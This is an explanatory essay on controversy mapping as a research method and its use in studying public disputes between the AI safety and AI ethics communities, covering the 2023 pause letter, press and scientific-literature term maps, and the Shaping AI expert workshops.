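# Controversy mapping and the debates over AI risk and AI ethics

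## What controversy mapping is and how a map is made

Controversy mapping is a method for describing public disputes over science and technology. Researchers who use it collect what the parties to a dispute have said and written, trace the connections among the people, organisations and texts involved, and display the result so that outsiders can navigate it. They do not try to judge who is right. They are most interested in sociotechnical controversies, in which nobody can settle the technical questions separately from the social ones. Climate change is the standard example, and AI has become another.

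Controversy mapping belongs to science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, use and dispute scientific knowledge and technology. Marres recalls in *Why Map Issues* (2015) that scholars in this field have argued for decades against the ideal of impartial knowledge and expect any content to have some bias. The method starts from the premise that no single standpoint is neutral, so a researcher does better to gather many.

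### From a classroom exercise to a research method

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and philosopher, began controversy mapping in the 1990s as a course at the École des Mines, an engineering school in Paris. His students followed one scientific or technical dispute for a year as it unfolded. The course was a practical form of actor-network theory, Latour's approach, which traces the links between people, organisations, texts and machines and treats all of them as able to make a difference. When people asked for instructions, Latour would tell them to "just look at controversies and tell what you see". Students expected this to be easy but soon found it difficult. Tommaso Venturini, one of Latour's teaching assistants, wrote two papers to document what it involved. *Diving in magma* (2010) covers how to observe a dispute, and *Building on faults* (2012) covers how to display it.

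By then the method was being used beyond teaching. MACOSPOL, a consortium of eight universities and research centres, was testing digital tools for it with European Union money. In 2009 Latour and his colleagues founded the médialab at Sciences Po in Paris, where social scientists, programmers and information designers work together. Venturini, Latour and two co-authors tell its history in *An unexpected journey* (2017). Venturini and Munk's *Controversy Mapping* (2022) was the first book-length introduction to the method.

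Venturini reads the word "just" as the demanding part of Latour's instruction. It means that researchers should not tie themselves to one theory or method. They should look from as many viewpoints as they can and listen to the participants more than to their own presumptions, because participants live with the issue for years, while sociologists study it for a shorter time. Latour called the aim second-degree objectivity, which means laying out the full extent of the disagreement, whereas ordinary objectivity rests on what everybody accepts.

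Controversy mapping studies disputes that are still open because disagreement brings out reasons that are hard to see once a matter is settled. Venturini compares this to learning how to bake a cake. A visitor to the kitchen learns little from the ingredients, the finished cake, or cooks who work fast and in silence, but can learn a great deal once the cooks start to argue over doses and cooking times. Settled technology is like the finished cake. STS scholars call it a "black box", something people use without asking how it came to be as it is. For fifty years nobody questioned that a modern airliner has jet engines. Then worries about carbon emissions led manufacturers to reconsider propellers, and the reasons for using jets came up for discussion again. In his lecture slides *On Social Cartography* (2018), Venturini quotes the sociologist Trevor Pinch, who likened controversies to experiments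 in which a researcher deliberately breaks an everyday rule to find out what the rule was, though in a controversy the scientists break it themselves.

A map made when a controversy is most heated may show opponents as further apart than they are in their daily work, because people in the middle of a dispute overstate their case and play down what they share with the other side.

### Choosing a dispute and following it

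Venturini admits that his definition of a controversy is loose. He describes it as a situation in which actors disagree, or rather agree that they disagree. It begins when they discover that they cannot ignore each other and ends when they have worked out a solid compromise. They need not fight openly, and the MACOSPOL partners wrote simply of "shared uncertainty". In a real controversy, the parties dispute the question as well as the answer. If the question is whether the world's temperature is rising, they will disagree about which parts of the world count, which instruments to trust, and how long a trend must last before it is more than a fluctuation. The parties are also unequal. Venturini notes that political leaders and arctic seals both had a stake in the Bali climate conference, but the leaders probably had more influence on it.

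He advises against four sorts of dispute:

- cold ones, where the parties agree on the main questions and will negotiate over the rest;
- past ones, unless the researcher can go back to the time when the outcome was open;
- boundless ones, such as global warming taken whole, which need enormous amounts of work;
- underground ones, where the parties keep their dealings secret and the researcher risks drifting into conspiracy theory.

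Technical disputes make good subjects for controversy mapping. In Venturini's teaching experience, they are easier to observe than other disputes because scientists argue in a more orderly way and leave better records.

By these standards, AI is hard to map. The debate over it is boundless, so a workable map can cover only part of it. Secrecy is also a problem, because much of what AI companies know about their models, and much of what their staff argue about, never reaches the public and so is missing from a map drawn from public documents.

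After choosing a dispute, the researcher examines it through a series of what Venturini calls lenses. The researcher starts with many competing statements and works out how they are connected in literatures. Someone who opposes testing genetically modified crops in open fields, for example, relies on other claims about cross-pollination, biodiversity and the precautionary principle, and those claims have their own supporting texts. Researchers can trace these connections by following citations or by linking words that occur together in a term map. *Procedure for moving from statements to debates* documents a simpler method, used in a study of electronic waste. The researchers searched their collection of texts for a list of "disagreement terms", extracted the passages containing them, and sorted the passages by issue, position and author in a mind-mapping program.

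A map also shows the actors behind the texts. An actor is anything whose presence or absence makes a difference that other actors notice. Venturini gives the example of the monarch butterfly. In 1999 scientists at Cornell University published an experiment which suggested that transgenic crops could severely harm its caterpillars. Protests followed, regulators blocked several authorisations, and the butterfly became an actor in a dispute in which it had previously played no part. Many scholars object that acting requires intention and that only humans can act. Venturini does not argue the point, replying that what matters for a mapmaker is to acknowledge every contribution fairly, whether or not it was intentional.

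Because no actor stands alone, the researcher next traces the networks that connect them. A transgenic seed, for example, is the product of field trials, patents, laboratory protocols and investment, and it links corporations, activists and legislators. The researcher then records the actors' visions of how the world should be, which Venturini calls "cosmos". People who promote modified crops in poor countries know that the crops will upset village life, and accept this for the sake of a richer society later. Their opponents often hold an ideal of traditional farming. A researcher who recorded only the two sides' claims about yields would miss what they are fighting for.

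The last lens, "cosmopolitics", is the most debatable. Venturini asks the researcher to give up the belief that an objective reality lies behind the competing visions and could settle the matter if everyone saw it clearly. He argues that people who claim privileged access to such a reality tend to use it to silence others, and that in practice the parties have to build a common world. This is a sensible warning about how disputes end, but it is much harder to accept as a claim about what is true. The earlier steps do not depend on it, since someone can believe there is a fact about whether a technology is dangerous and still want an accurate account of who believes what.

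### The displays, and how much room each party gets

A map has to be simpler than the dispute or nobody will use it. Venturini proposes making many maps, each of one aspect, and publishing the underlying documents with them so that readers can undo any simplification they distrust. His model is a website with nine layers. Four are preparatory: a glossary of what the parties do not dispute, an archive of sources, an analysis of the scientific literature, and a review of media and public opinion. The other five are the displays themselves.

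A tree of disagreement starts from a general question and branches into narrower ones, showing how disputes over details grow out of disputes over principle. A map of the dispute's scale shows the larger controversies it belongs to and the smaller ones it contains. A timeline gives the order of events. Because a controversy can be quiet for years and then intensify within a week, a digital timeline that readers can enlarge works better than a printed one. A table compares the actors' arguments and visions and marks where they overlap.

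The remaining display, the network diagram, shows the links that somebody chose to record. It is the best known display and has drawn the most criticism. In actor-network theory, an actor can break up into a network and a network can become a single actor, but a picture of fixed dots and lines conveys neither change. Boullier (2018), in *Medialab stories*, criticised the médialab on this ground, arguing that its researchers mostly used the structure of web links to analyse social positions and so could not account for how ideas spread. Venturini conceded much of this in his 2018 slides, where he wrote that "graphs are not actor-networks". He also noted that digital records are partial and that the dots and lines in a graph are usually all of one kind, though the things they stand for are not.

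Because the researcher must listen to everyone, a map could end up giving a crank as much space as a scientific consensus. To avoid this false balance, Venturini says that each viewpoint should get visibility in proportion to its standing in the dispute. He notes that beginners often assume they owe evolutionists and creationists the same treatment, which he dismisses as a talk show's idea of fairness. A map of the climate debate should therefore show that scientists who accept global warming outnumber their opponents by ten to one (his figure), while still including the opponents.

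Standing, however, has three components for Venturini. The first is representativeness, or how many actors share the view. The second is influence, since a few well-placed actors can shape a dispute. The third is interest, since a small minority may deserve space because it questions what everyone else takes for granted, and without dissenting minorities there would be no controversy to map. These components can conflict, and Venturini lets researchers choose among them if they justify the choice. His rule rules out equal time for both sides but still relies on the mapmaker's judgement, so two careful researchers could follow it and draw quite different maps of the same dispute.

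### An example: the pause letter and the reply

Disputes over AI often involve two research communities. The AI safety community is concerned mainly with loss of control over advanced AI and with catastrophic harm, while the AI ethics community is concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. In March 2023, people from both communities clashed in public over an open letter. The example below uses their exchange to illustrate the steps and is not a published study.

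The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 31 March, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute for AI ethics. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". The four had earlier written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which criticised large language models for their environmental costs and biases. The Shaping AI project later studied that paper as a controversy in its own right.

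Mapping begins with the statements and their literatures. The letter opens with the claim that advanced AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity", and a footnote cites twelve works in support. The alphabetical list puts "Stochastic Parrots" directly above Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of AI safety. Gebru objected in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*: "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work is also in the footnote, objected too. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, she thinks AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make existential problems such as climate change worse. A program that maps citations would link the letter to both papers and place them in one literature, and only someone who reads the texts would learn that Gebru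 and Dori-Hacohen reject the connection.

The actors include the institute, the four critics, the laboratories and prominent signatories such as Elon Musk. GPT-4 also passes Venturini's test, since the whole demand depends on it as a threshold. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful. But the critics insist that responsibility lies with people and companies, so a mapmaker who lists a model as an actor beside the company that built it may appear to take sides on a point in dispute. Venturini's reply about fair acknowledgement helps only if the map also records who made the model and who profits from it.

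The network shows some of this. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, and Musk had co-founded OpenAI before leaving it on bad terms, as PC Gamer reported. Mitchell had led research on ethical AI at Google and now worked at Hugging Face, another AI company. Such ties help explain who heard whom, but we can't use them to judge whether anyone's argument was sound.

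The signatories' vision of the world was a "flourishing future with AI", once developers had made it safe and society had had time to adapt. The critics rejected the idea of adapting. They wrote that the race towards larger models is "not a preordained path" but a series of decisions "driven by the profit motive". They also described the institute as longtermist, meaning that it belongs to a school of thought that gives great weight to the people of the far future. That word does not appear in the letter, so a careful mapper would record it as the critics' description and look for the institute's own account before treating it as fact.

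A tree of disagreement soon has more than two branches. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, agreed in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) that misinformation, effects on work and safety were real risks, but not in the form the signatories described. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thought a pause was far too little and wanted development shut down. Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments, a post on the forum LessWrong, links to his essay and adds another position, that a pause by a few laboratories alone would probably have done harm and that the ability to stop together is what matters.

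| Party | Main concern | Position on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | An uncontrolled race to build more powerful systems | At least six months, with a government moratorium if laboratories refuse |
| Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media, concentrated power | The wrong focus; regulate companies for transparency and accountability |
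| Kapoor and Narayanan | Misinformation, effects on work and safety, in less speculative forms | The letter misdescribes the risks |
| Yudkowsky | Advanced AI itself | Not enough; shut development down |
| Mati | Weak ability to coordinate and to foresee risk | Useful only if laboratories stop together |

The parties' positions also overlap. The critics agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021; Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the passage. On the scale of disputes, watermarking is a smaller controversy within this one, and who should control powerful technology is a larger one around it. The timeline shows what the Future of Life Institute did after March 2023. In October of that year, it joined the youth organisation Encode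 Justice in a letter on both present harms and emerging threats. In 2025 it went beyond a pause, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in March 2026 it published a declaration that warned of "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", which is close to what the four critics had complained of.

A mapmaker has to decide how much room to give each side. The pause letter lists 31,810 signatures, but the reply was never a petition, so its four authors can't be compared with that total. Some early signatures were also forged, including Xi Jinping's, until the institute introduced checks. The letter has more influence because of its famous signatories and wealthy donor. A mapmaker might still give the reply more room for its interest, since it challenges the assumption that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories decide to build. Going by signatures alone would leave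 the four critics almost no room, although the letter cites their paper in support of its opening claim.

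## What maps of newspapers and scientific papers show

Nobody can read five years of newspaper coverage of AI, so researchers who want to map it use software to count words and then read a selection themselves. Maxime Crépel and Dominique Cardon, two sociologists at the Sciences Po médialab, did this for the American and British press. *Robots vs algorithmes*, their 2022 paper, describes two kinds of criticism with different vocabularies. One concerns autonomous machines that may one day replace or overpower people, and the other concerns software already in use, which critics accuse of bias, surveillance and censorship.

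### How the press map was made

Crépel and Cardon searched a press database for articles published from 2015 to 2019 in 47 national news sources, 27 American and 20 British. Their search terms were "artificial intelligence", "AI", "algorithm", "machine learning", "deep learning" and "neural network". They excluded Amnesty International, Air India and the artist Ai Weiwei to avoid irrelevant articles. The search produced 29,342 articles. The yearly number rose by 163%, while coverage of art, culture, the economy and technology in general stayed fairly stable.

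To find the critical articles, they labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort new cases. They then checked its results and retrained it several times. A headline counted as critical if it made an explicitly negative point about a computing system, so "Robots put jobs at risk" was included but "AI to create more than 7m jobs" was not. The classifier picked out 2,091 articles, or 7.1% of the total. Crépel, Do and colleagues had described the technique a year earlier in *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods* (2021).

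The map therefore covers about one article in fourteen, selected by headline. A critical article with a neutral headline would probably have been left out, while a fairly mild one with an alarming headline could have been included. Crépel and Cardon say they wanted a wide range of themes and do not claim that the collection is representative.

The researchers made a term map from the full text of these articles. Their software extracted 2,991 words and phrases and linked any two that occurred in the same sentence, which gave 54,062 links. One program placed strongly linked terms close together. Another found 23 clusters, which are groups of terms more densely linked to each other than to the rest. Each article went into a single cluster, and the researchers chose a name for each cluster by looking at its most common terms.

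The largest cluster, "Web Algorithms", holds 22% of the critical articles. Its articles cover Facebook's news feed, YouTube's recommendations and Google's search results, under headlines such as "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". "Future of AI" is second with 18% and lies at the opposite end of the map. Its articles warn that machines will surpass people or wipe them out. "Job automation" has 14%, "Killer robots" 11% and "Facial recognition" 10%, so these five clusters account for three quarters of the criticism. Smaller clusters include chatbots, self-driving cars, sex robots, deepfakes and medical algorithms.

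### Robots and algorithms

Crépel and Cardon interpret the map as a scale of autonomy. It runs from algorithms inside everyday websites and phones, through voice assistants and chatbots, to machines with their own bodies, such as drones and robots. The researchers trace the contrast between the two ends to Stanford in the 1960s, where John McCarthy wanted to give machines their own intelligence and Doug Engelbart wanted computers to extend people's abilities.

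To compare the two ends, they cut the map in half. The "robots" half has 9 clusters and 53% of the articles, and the "algorithms" half has 14 clusters and 47%. They then sorted about two thirds of the terms by hand into categories such as technical systems, people and issues.

| | "Robots" half | "Algorithms" half |
|---|---|---|
| Technical agents | Robots, machines, weapons, drones | Facial recognition, search engines, recommendation algorithms |
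| Companies | Tesla, Uber, IBM, Nvidia | Facebook, Google, Amazon, YouTube |
| Victims | Humankind; also workers, drivers, soldiers | Users, children, women, black people, trans people |
| Issues | Human extinction, arms race, control problem, job losses | Bias, discrimination, privacy, surveillance, fake news |
| Typical verbs | Destroy, enslave, surpass, replace | Censor, spy, discriminate, amplify |
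| Time horizon | "The next 50 years", "this century" | "This week", "recent months" |
| People named | Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Toby Walsh | Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Donald Trump |

The people named in critical articles (the last row) include both critics and their targets. Musk appears largely as someone who warns about AI, while Zuckerberg runs a company that the articles criticise.

For the verbs and the expressions of time, Crépel and Cardon calculated how strongly each term leans towards one half:

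score = log [ p(term | algorithms) / p(term | robots) ]

Here p(term | algorithms) and p(term | robots) are the term's relative frequencies in the algorithms half and the robots half. The formula as printed has the algorithms frequency in both the numerator and the denominator, which would make every score zero. In a hypothetical example, "censor" accounts for 8 of every 1,000 verbs in the algorithms half and 1 of every 1,000 in the robots half. The ratio is 8, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 2.1. If "destroy" has the opposite frequencies, the ratio is 1/8 and the score is about −2.1. A verb that is equally common in both halves scores 0. The score measures only how unevenly a verb is split between the halves, so a rare verb can score as high as a common one.

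This is weaker evidence for two camps than the table may suggest. The software found 23 clusters, but Crépel and Cardon themselves divided them into two groups of similar size. They acknowledge that a few terms near the middle fell on an unexpected side. Some difference in vocabulary was also bound to appear, because the layout had already put words that occur together near each other. But the method did not require one half to concern decades and the other weeks, and that contrast is probably the most interesting result.

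However, the points on the map are words, so the map can't show on its own whether the people who worry about AI belong to two camps. The same journalist can write about killer robots one day and facial recognition the next, and an article that discusses both still counts in only one half of the map.

The robots half also covers more than AI safety. "Future of AI" accounts for only 18 of its 53 percentage points, while job automation and killer robots together account for 25. Crépel and Cardon conclude that this half offers no political way out of the conflict between people and machines, while criticism of algorithms leads to regulators and courts. Yet the issue terms they list for the robots half include "ban", "petition", "human oversight" and "lack of accountability", and scientists who call for a ban on autonomous weapons are making a political demand.

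Crépel and Cardon call the warnings about robots "prophecy" and keep the word "critique" for complaints about algorithms. With these labels they judge the dispute as well as describe it. In their view, the warnings had become detached from the real technology. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, did not descend from the research that had inspired the dream of an autonomous machine, and the press had brought back an older generation of futurologists to talk about it. They made this judgement in 2022, and counting words could not have established it. Since then, AI companies have released agents that write software and use websites over many steps with little supervision, so autonomy is no longer so remote from the real technology.

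Crépel and Cardon also see a connection between the two halves. Critics of algorithms often describe them as black boxes that even their designers cannot control, and the researchers regard this description as a remnant of the idea of the autonomous robot.

French newspapers were divided by their politics, and much of the difference was over whether AI was mainly a matter of rights or of growth. Warnings about AI became prominent in the French press in 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Musk and others signed an open letter on autonomous weapons, and coverage surged in 2018, when President Macron announced a national AI strategy. Criticism of systems already in use grew after Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019. From 2020 to mid-2022 *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix*, on the left and centre-left, shared a vocabulary of facial recognition, civil liberties and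 regulation. *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune*, on the right and centre-right, wrote more about economics, innovation and national policy.

French discussion on X, formerly Twitter, shows people more directly, because retweets link accounts. In 2020–2022, think tanks, digital specialists and analysts formed the largest community, with about 40% of the users. A group that spread far-right and conspiracy content had just over 4%, and technology critics and left-leaning users had less than 2%. Most users discussing AI were promoting it or following it for their work.

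### How newspapers cool a dispute

The médialab map leaves out the 93% of articles that the classifier did not label critical. In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) asked why mainstream Canadian coverage of AI contains so little controversy. They interviewed journalists and ran a topic model, which groups texts by the words they tend to share, on articles from five major newspapers. They use "freezing out" to describe the processes that cool down a debate over the merits of a technology, producing the kind of cold dispute that Venturini advises mapmakers to avoid.

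*Entraîner l'actualité*, a report by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues for the four-country research project Shaping AI, examines how the Canadian press covered AI from 2012 to 2021. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles appeared in the business pages. Across French and English, 2,526 articles dealt with business, the economy and the funding of AI, and another 2,010 with possible applications. Journalists looked for stories that readers could connect with their own lives, so gadgets and self-driving cars got more attention than social or technical details. One of the 14 journalists interviewed described a general acceptance that AI research and deployment would inevitably continue. The Canadian government, meanwhile, had put more than 1.5 billion dollars into the field.

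Disputes broke out, for example over the facial recognition company Clearview AI and over Sidewalk Labs in Toronto. They soon dropped out of the news without anyone having to suppress them, and favourable coverage resumed. On this account, reporters, experts, entrepreneurs and officials promoted Canada's AI industry by doing their usual work together.

A lack of controversy in news coverage is therefore poor evidence that people agree. But coverage can only freeze a dispute that is active elsewhere, and Dandurand and colleagues point to debates in research and policy. Most of the scientific literature, however, contains little controversy.

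### What scientists write about algorithms

Munk, Venturini's co-author on the textbook, mapped that literature with colleagues in Denmark. For *Beyond artificial intelligence controversies*, Munk, Jacomy and colleagues (2024) searched the Scopus database for abstracts from English-language journals, published between 2011 and 2021, that mentioned algorithms, machine learning or AI in the title, keywords or text. They collected all 1,004,003 matches, drew a term map, ran 235 searches on its clusters and read samples of the results.

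The scientists overwhelmingly presented algorithms as solutions to problems that had nothing to do with AI, such as diagnosing diseases, removing clouds from satellite images, modeling molecules and distributing power from wind farms. Few wrote about AI in general. The abstracts that mentioned algorithms outnumbered those that mentioned artificial intelligence by about 27 to one.

Munk and colleagues then searched the abstracts for 18 issues taken from AIAAIC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI. Many of the search terms had other meanings in the abstracts. "Fairness" could refer to the sharing of signals in a wireless network, and a paper on "appropriateness" used machine learning to check whether doctors were giving blood transfusions when they should. Algorithms appeared most clearly as a problem in abstracts on bias and discrimination, for example in predictive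 policing and machine translation.

The incident database and the scientific literature differ most clearly on fakes. In 58 of the database's 72 incidents with "fake" in the title, the problem was AI-generated content. Of the 1,199 abstracts about fakes in the literature, 56% were about detecting them. The fakes in these abstracts included green tea, ceramics and banknotes.

Scientific abstracts show little controversy partly because nobody expects an abstract to list every objection to a method. For example, one paper on detecting fake smiles aimed to help build computers that respond better to human emotions. Munk and colleagues classified its algorithm as one that solves a problem, though they think it highly likely that such systems will cause disputes elsewhere.

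The search method also made controversy less likely to appear. "Algorithm" is a very broad search term. Munk and colleagues maintain that most of the papers concern machine learning, but their own examples include solving differential equations and scheduling production, which few people would have in mind when they argue about AI. They also searched only journals, and much research on AI appears at conferences. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was a conference paper, so the map leaves out one of the best-known controversies in the field. Their collection ends in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The finding that explicit controversy is marginal holds for the uses of algorithms across the sciences, but it is much weaker evidence about the smaller group of researchers who study AI itself.

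A later version of the map is twice as large. According to Grounding AI's *About the Project*, it includes 2,015,031 papers, and the makers found 4,062 groups of papers similar enough to describe what algorithms do in each. They used language models to classify and summarise the papers. In Grounding AI's *Methodology*, they warn that such models can produce plausible summaries containing false information, and say they had to take precautions against this. At the Danish Technical Museum, the map covered 100 square metres of floor and visitors walked across it. In *Grounding AI*, Ficozzi, Rodighiero and colleagues (2026) published a version that folds like a city map.

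Ficozzi, Munk and colleagues deliberately gave museum visitors no overview. In *Deflation as a Metascience Strategy*, they explain that this approach, which they call deflation, was meant to show people thousands of particular applications, from medical diagnosis to predicting when a bus will arrive, and never "AI as such".

The idea draws on an argument by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), she asks how AI came to be accepted as a thing despite the many controversies about it. Her answer is partly that the controversies help, because two people who argue over whether AI will save or ruin society have already agreed that there is one thing called AI with the power to do either. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, she describes "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Investors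 can put money into "AI" without anyone saying which technique will solve which problem.

The label "AI" makes controversy mapping difficult. Researchers who search newspapers for "AI" and map the results group together whatever journalists call AI, even if those things have little in common. Crépel and Cardon tried to avoid this by using the neutral term "calculating agents", and their map shows that journalists use "AI" for very different machines.

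However, deflation can obscure concerns that do not belong to any single application, such as the fear of losing control over very capable general systems, or the complaint that a few companies control the computers and data behind many applications. A map that divides AI into 4,062 uses has no obvious place for these concerns, so it can make both AI safety and AI ethics look smaller than they are. Ficozzi and colleagues reply that they do not mean to take the politics out of AI, and that smaller questions are easier for the public to debate. That is plausible for medical diagnosis and bus arrivals, but less so for a single model that people use for thousands of different tasks.

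### Positions without movement

Boullier complained that the médialab's maps of web links show positions and miss how ideas spread. His complaint applies to term maps as well. If "Elon Musk" and "human extinction" often appear in the same sentence, the software links them. The link looks the same whether Musk took the idea from Bostrom, a reporter asked him about it, or an editor added his name to attract readers. Venturini had this limitation in mind when he wrote that graphs are not actor-networks. To describe an actor-network, a researcher would have to follow the warning about extinction from a book to an interview to a headline, and record who changed it along the way.

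In Crépel and Cardon's yearly counts, critical articles on facial recognition and deepfakes rose sharply in 2019, while those on killer robots, sex robots and self-driving cars peaked in 2017 and 2018 and then declined. Non-critical articles on four of these subjects (facial recognition, deepfakes, sex robots and self-driving cars) followed much the same pattern. Crépel and Cardon infer that criticism of a technology appears at the same time as the publicity for it, not afterwards. Yearly totals cannot show where reporters got the criticism, which might have come from campaigners, researchers or other newspapers.

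## What experts said when asked: the Shaping AI project

Newspapers and scientific abstracts contain only the disagreements that somebody chose to publish. The Shaping AI project, which produced the Canadian press study, also asked people directly what troubled them about AI. Its teams in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada studied disputes from 2012 to 2022. Christian Katzenbach, of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, led the project, and Noortje Marres led the British team at the University of Warwick. Donato Ricci and Dominique Cardon worked on it at the Sciences Po médialab, and Jonathan Roberge and Fenwick McKelvey in Canada. According to the University of Warwick's *Shaping 21st Century AI*, national research foundations gave the project 1.7 million euros.

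### Asking instead of watching

The British team explained its reasons in Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023). In all four countries, promotional claims from industry strongly influenced what researchers, journalists and governments said about AI. Since about 2016, people had also defined so many different problems with AI, from misinformation to physical harm, that they had not settled on one definition. In the dispute over genetically modified food, the risks experts identified had directly informed how governments defined the problem. With AI, governments preferred flexible arrangements such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and it remained unclear how experts' warnings would lead to rules.

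Industry had a large share of the debate, and mapping the debate as it stood would have reproduced that share. Marres and her colleagues therefore used a method they call controversy elicitation. They ask informed people which controversies matter, including ones that others may have overlooked, and then select and evaluate the controversies with them. In *The Shape-Shifter*, Gobbo, Marres and colleagues (2026) present the method as a way to support problematisation, the process by which people come to define something as a public problem of a particular kind.

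Latour told his students to look at controversies and describe what they saw. Researchers who elicit controversies also decide whom to ask, and then give the chosen disputes a new audience. In 2015, Marres had defended a similar departure from impartial observation when she wrote about the bias of digital sources. Her example was a 2012 conference in Dubai on internet governance. When she traced the links between websites that discussed the conference, Twitter was at the centre of the network. This could mean that campaigners were organising on Twitter, or only that many websites had added a Twitter button.

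Marres thought it a mistake to remove such effects from the data, as a cautious researcher would, because publicity is part of a dispute. The Dubai conference took place behind closed doors, and during it somebody put many of its documents online. Leaks are typical of internet culture, but this one was also a pointed response to the organisers' secrecy, so a researcher who filtered it out would have lost part of the controversy. Marres concluded that researchers should study the medium's influence along with the dispute, though she admitted that they may end up describing Twitter when they meant to describe a controversy.

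The British team's consultation applies this reasoning to people instead of websites. If no group of experts is neutral, researchers can choose a standpoint openly and report what people see from it. This is a reasonable way to find neglected problems, but it means readers cannot treat the answers as a survey of expert opinion on AI.

### What the British experts named

In autumn 2021 the Warwick researchers invited UK-based experts in "AI and society" to name the most important, and possibly overlooked, AI controversies of the previous ten years. They defined "expert" broadly to include activists, policymakers and artists as well as academics.

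Respondents named facial recognition most often, especially its use in schools, streets and public transport. Corporate research culture and bias in data and machines were also major concerns. Respondents also raised lack of transparency, data taken without consent, worker exploitation, threats to academic freedom, and public bodies that used commercial software without assessing the risks. Many respondents named specific systems, such as the language models GPT and BERT or Amazon's hiring software. The controversies named also included a person, Timnit Gebru, who had left Google in 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

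Many of the problems the experts named come from how companies build AI and who owns the data and computers. The team inferred that these experts see AI as controversial even before a hospital or a school starts to use it. The team based this inference on the range of answers, since the topic at the top of the list is itself a use of AI.

For closer study the researchers chose the disputes for which respondents had suggested the most research publications, counting think-tank reports and investigative journalism as research. They took five to the next stage:

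- COMPAS, software that American courts used to score how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and which the news organisation ProPublica found to be racially biased in 2016;
- the sharing of patients' data between the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital in London, and Google's AI company DeepMind;
- "Gaydar", the nickname for a study in which two researchers used neural networks to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces;
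- "Stochastic Parrots", over the risks of large language models and Google's treatment of the paper's authors;
- machine learning as a route to AI, a long argument over whether neural networks can ever lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind.

The public archive of the project's Twitter data covers six disputes. *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022* (Marres, 2025) lists facial recognition separately from "Gaydar", whereas Gobbo and colleagues put "Gaydar" under facial recognition. Facial recognition, the subject experts had named most often, therefore reached the later workshop only as a dispute over one research paper. The cameras in schools and streets, which had prompted many of the experts' answers, were not among the five disputes discussed there.

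### The shape of a Twitter argument

The respondents had named Twitter as a prominent place for debate, so the team collected tweets on each dispute. Shaping AI's *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023) describes the procedure. A program searched the whole Twitter archive for phrases such as "stochastic parrots" or for links to a particular paper, and saved each matching tweet with the conversation around it. The researchers then selected the relevant conversations by hand.

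Gobbo and colleagues drew each conversation as a rectangle. Its width represents the largest number of replies branching from one tweet, and its depth represents the longest chain of successive replies. Forty replies to one tweet that nobody answers make a wide, shallow rectangle, while two people replying to each other 40 times make a narrow, deep one. Conversations about COMPAS were the widest of the five, and those about "Stochastic Parrots" were the deepest. The researchers take width as a sign of an inclusive debate and depth as a sign of a specialist one. That is a loose measure, because a long exchange can also be a quarrel between two people.

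Activists and people from the technology industry were the most prominent participants, and academic researchers were also well represented. Policymakers, lawyers and doctors were prominent only in the NHS dispute. The team describes participation as "diverse but relatively narrow".

Some of that narrowness comes from the method. Several searches looked for links to academic papers, which favours people who read them. To find out who was speaking, the team had a language model sort 1,000 randomly chosen users per dispute into categories such as media, activism and tech industry, based on their profile texts. None of the categories was for politicians or officials, so the scarcity of policymakers is not a reliable finding.

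### Cardboard and plasticine

On 10 March 2023, about 35 people recruited from the consultation's respondents met in London to judge the five disputes. They came from campaign groups such as Amnesty, from the government's Office for AI, from companies including AstraZeneca, and from universities and the arts. The researchers presented their provisional results and seated the participants in groups of five to seven, with one dispute per table. Each group had a dossier with a timeline, a list of actors, the main publications and the Twitter analysis.

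The groups then used the Shape-shifter, a kit that Gobbo and colleagues had designed for the day. Participants judged a dispute on five scales: whether it concerned minor issues or major harms, whether experts or the public took part, whether it was local or global, whether few or many held power and responsibility, and whether it was easy or hard to solve. For each scale, everyone cut a strip of cardboard to the length of their answer, wrote a reason on it and pushed it onto a nail. Each group then agreed on a single length and cut it from thicker card. Finally, they used plasticine to model the dispute as they would like it to be.

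| Dispute | Seriousness | Who takes part | Reach | Solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Major | Experts and policymakers | Local | Easy and hard |
| NHS and DeepMind | Minor and major | Experts and publics | Local | Easy and hard |
| "Gaydar" | Major | Experts and everybody | Local and global | Hard |
| "Stochastic Parrots" | Major | Experts | Local and global | Hard |
| Machine learning as a route to AI | Minor and major | Experts | Local and global | Mostly easy |

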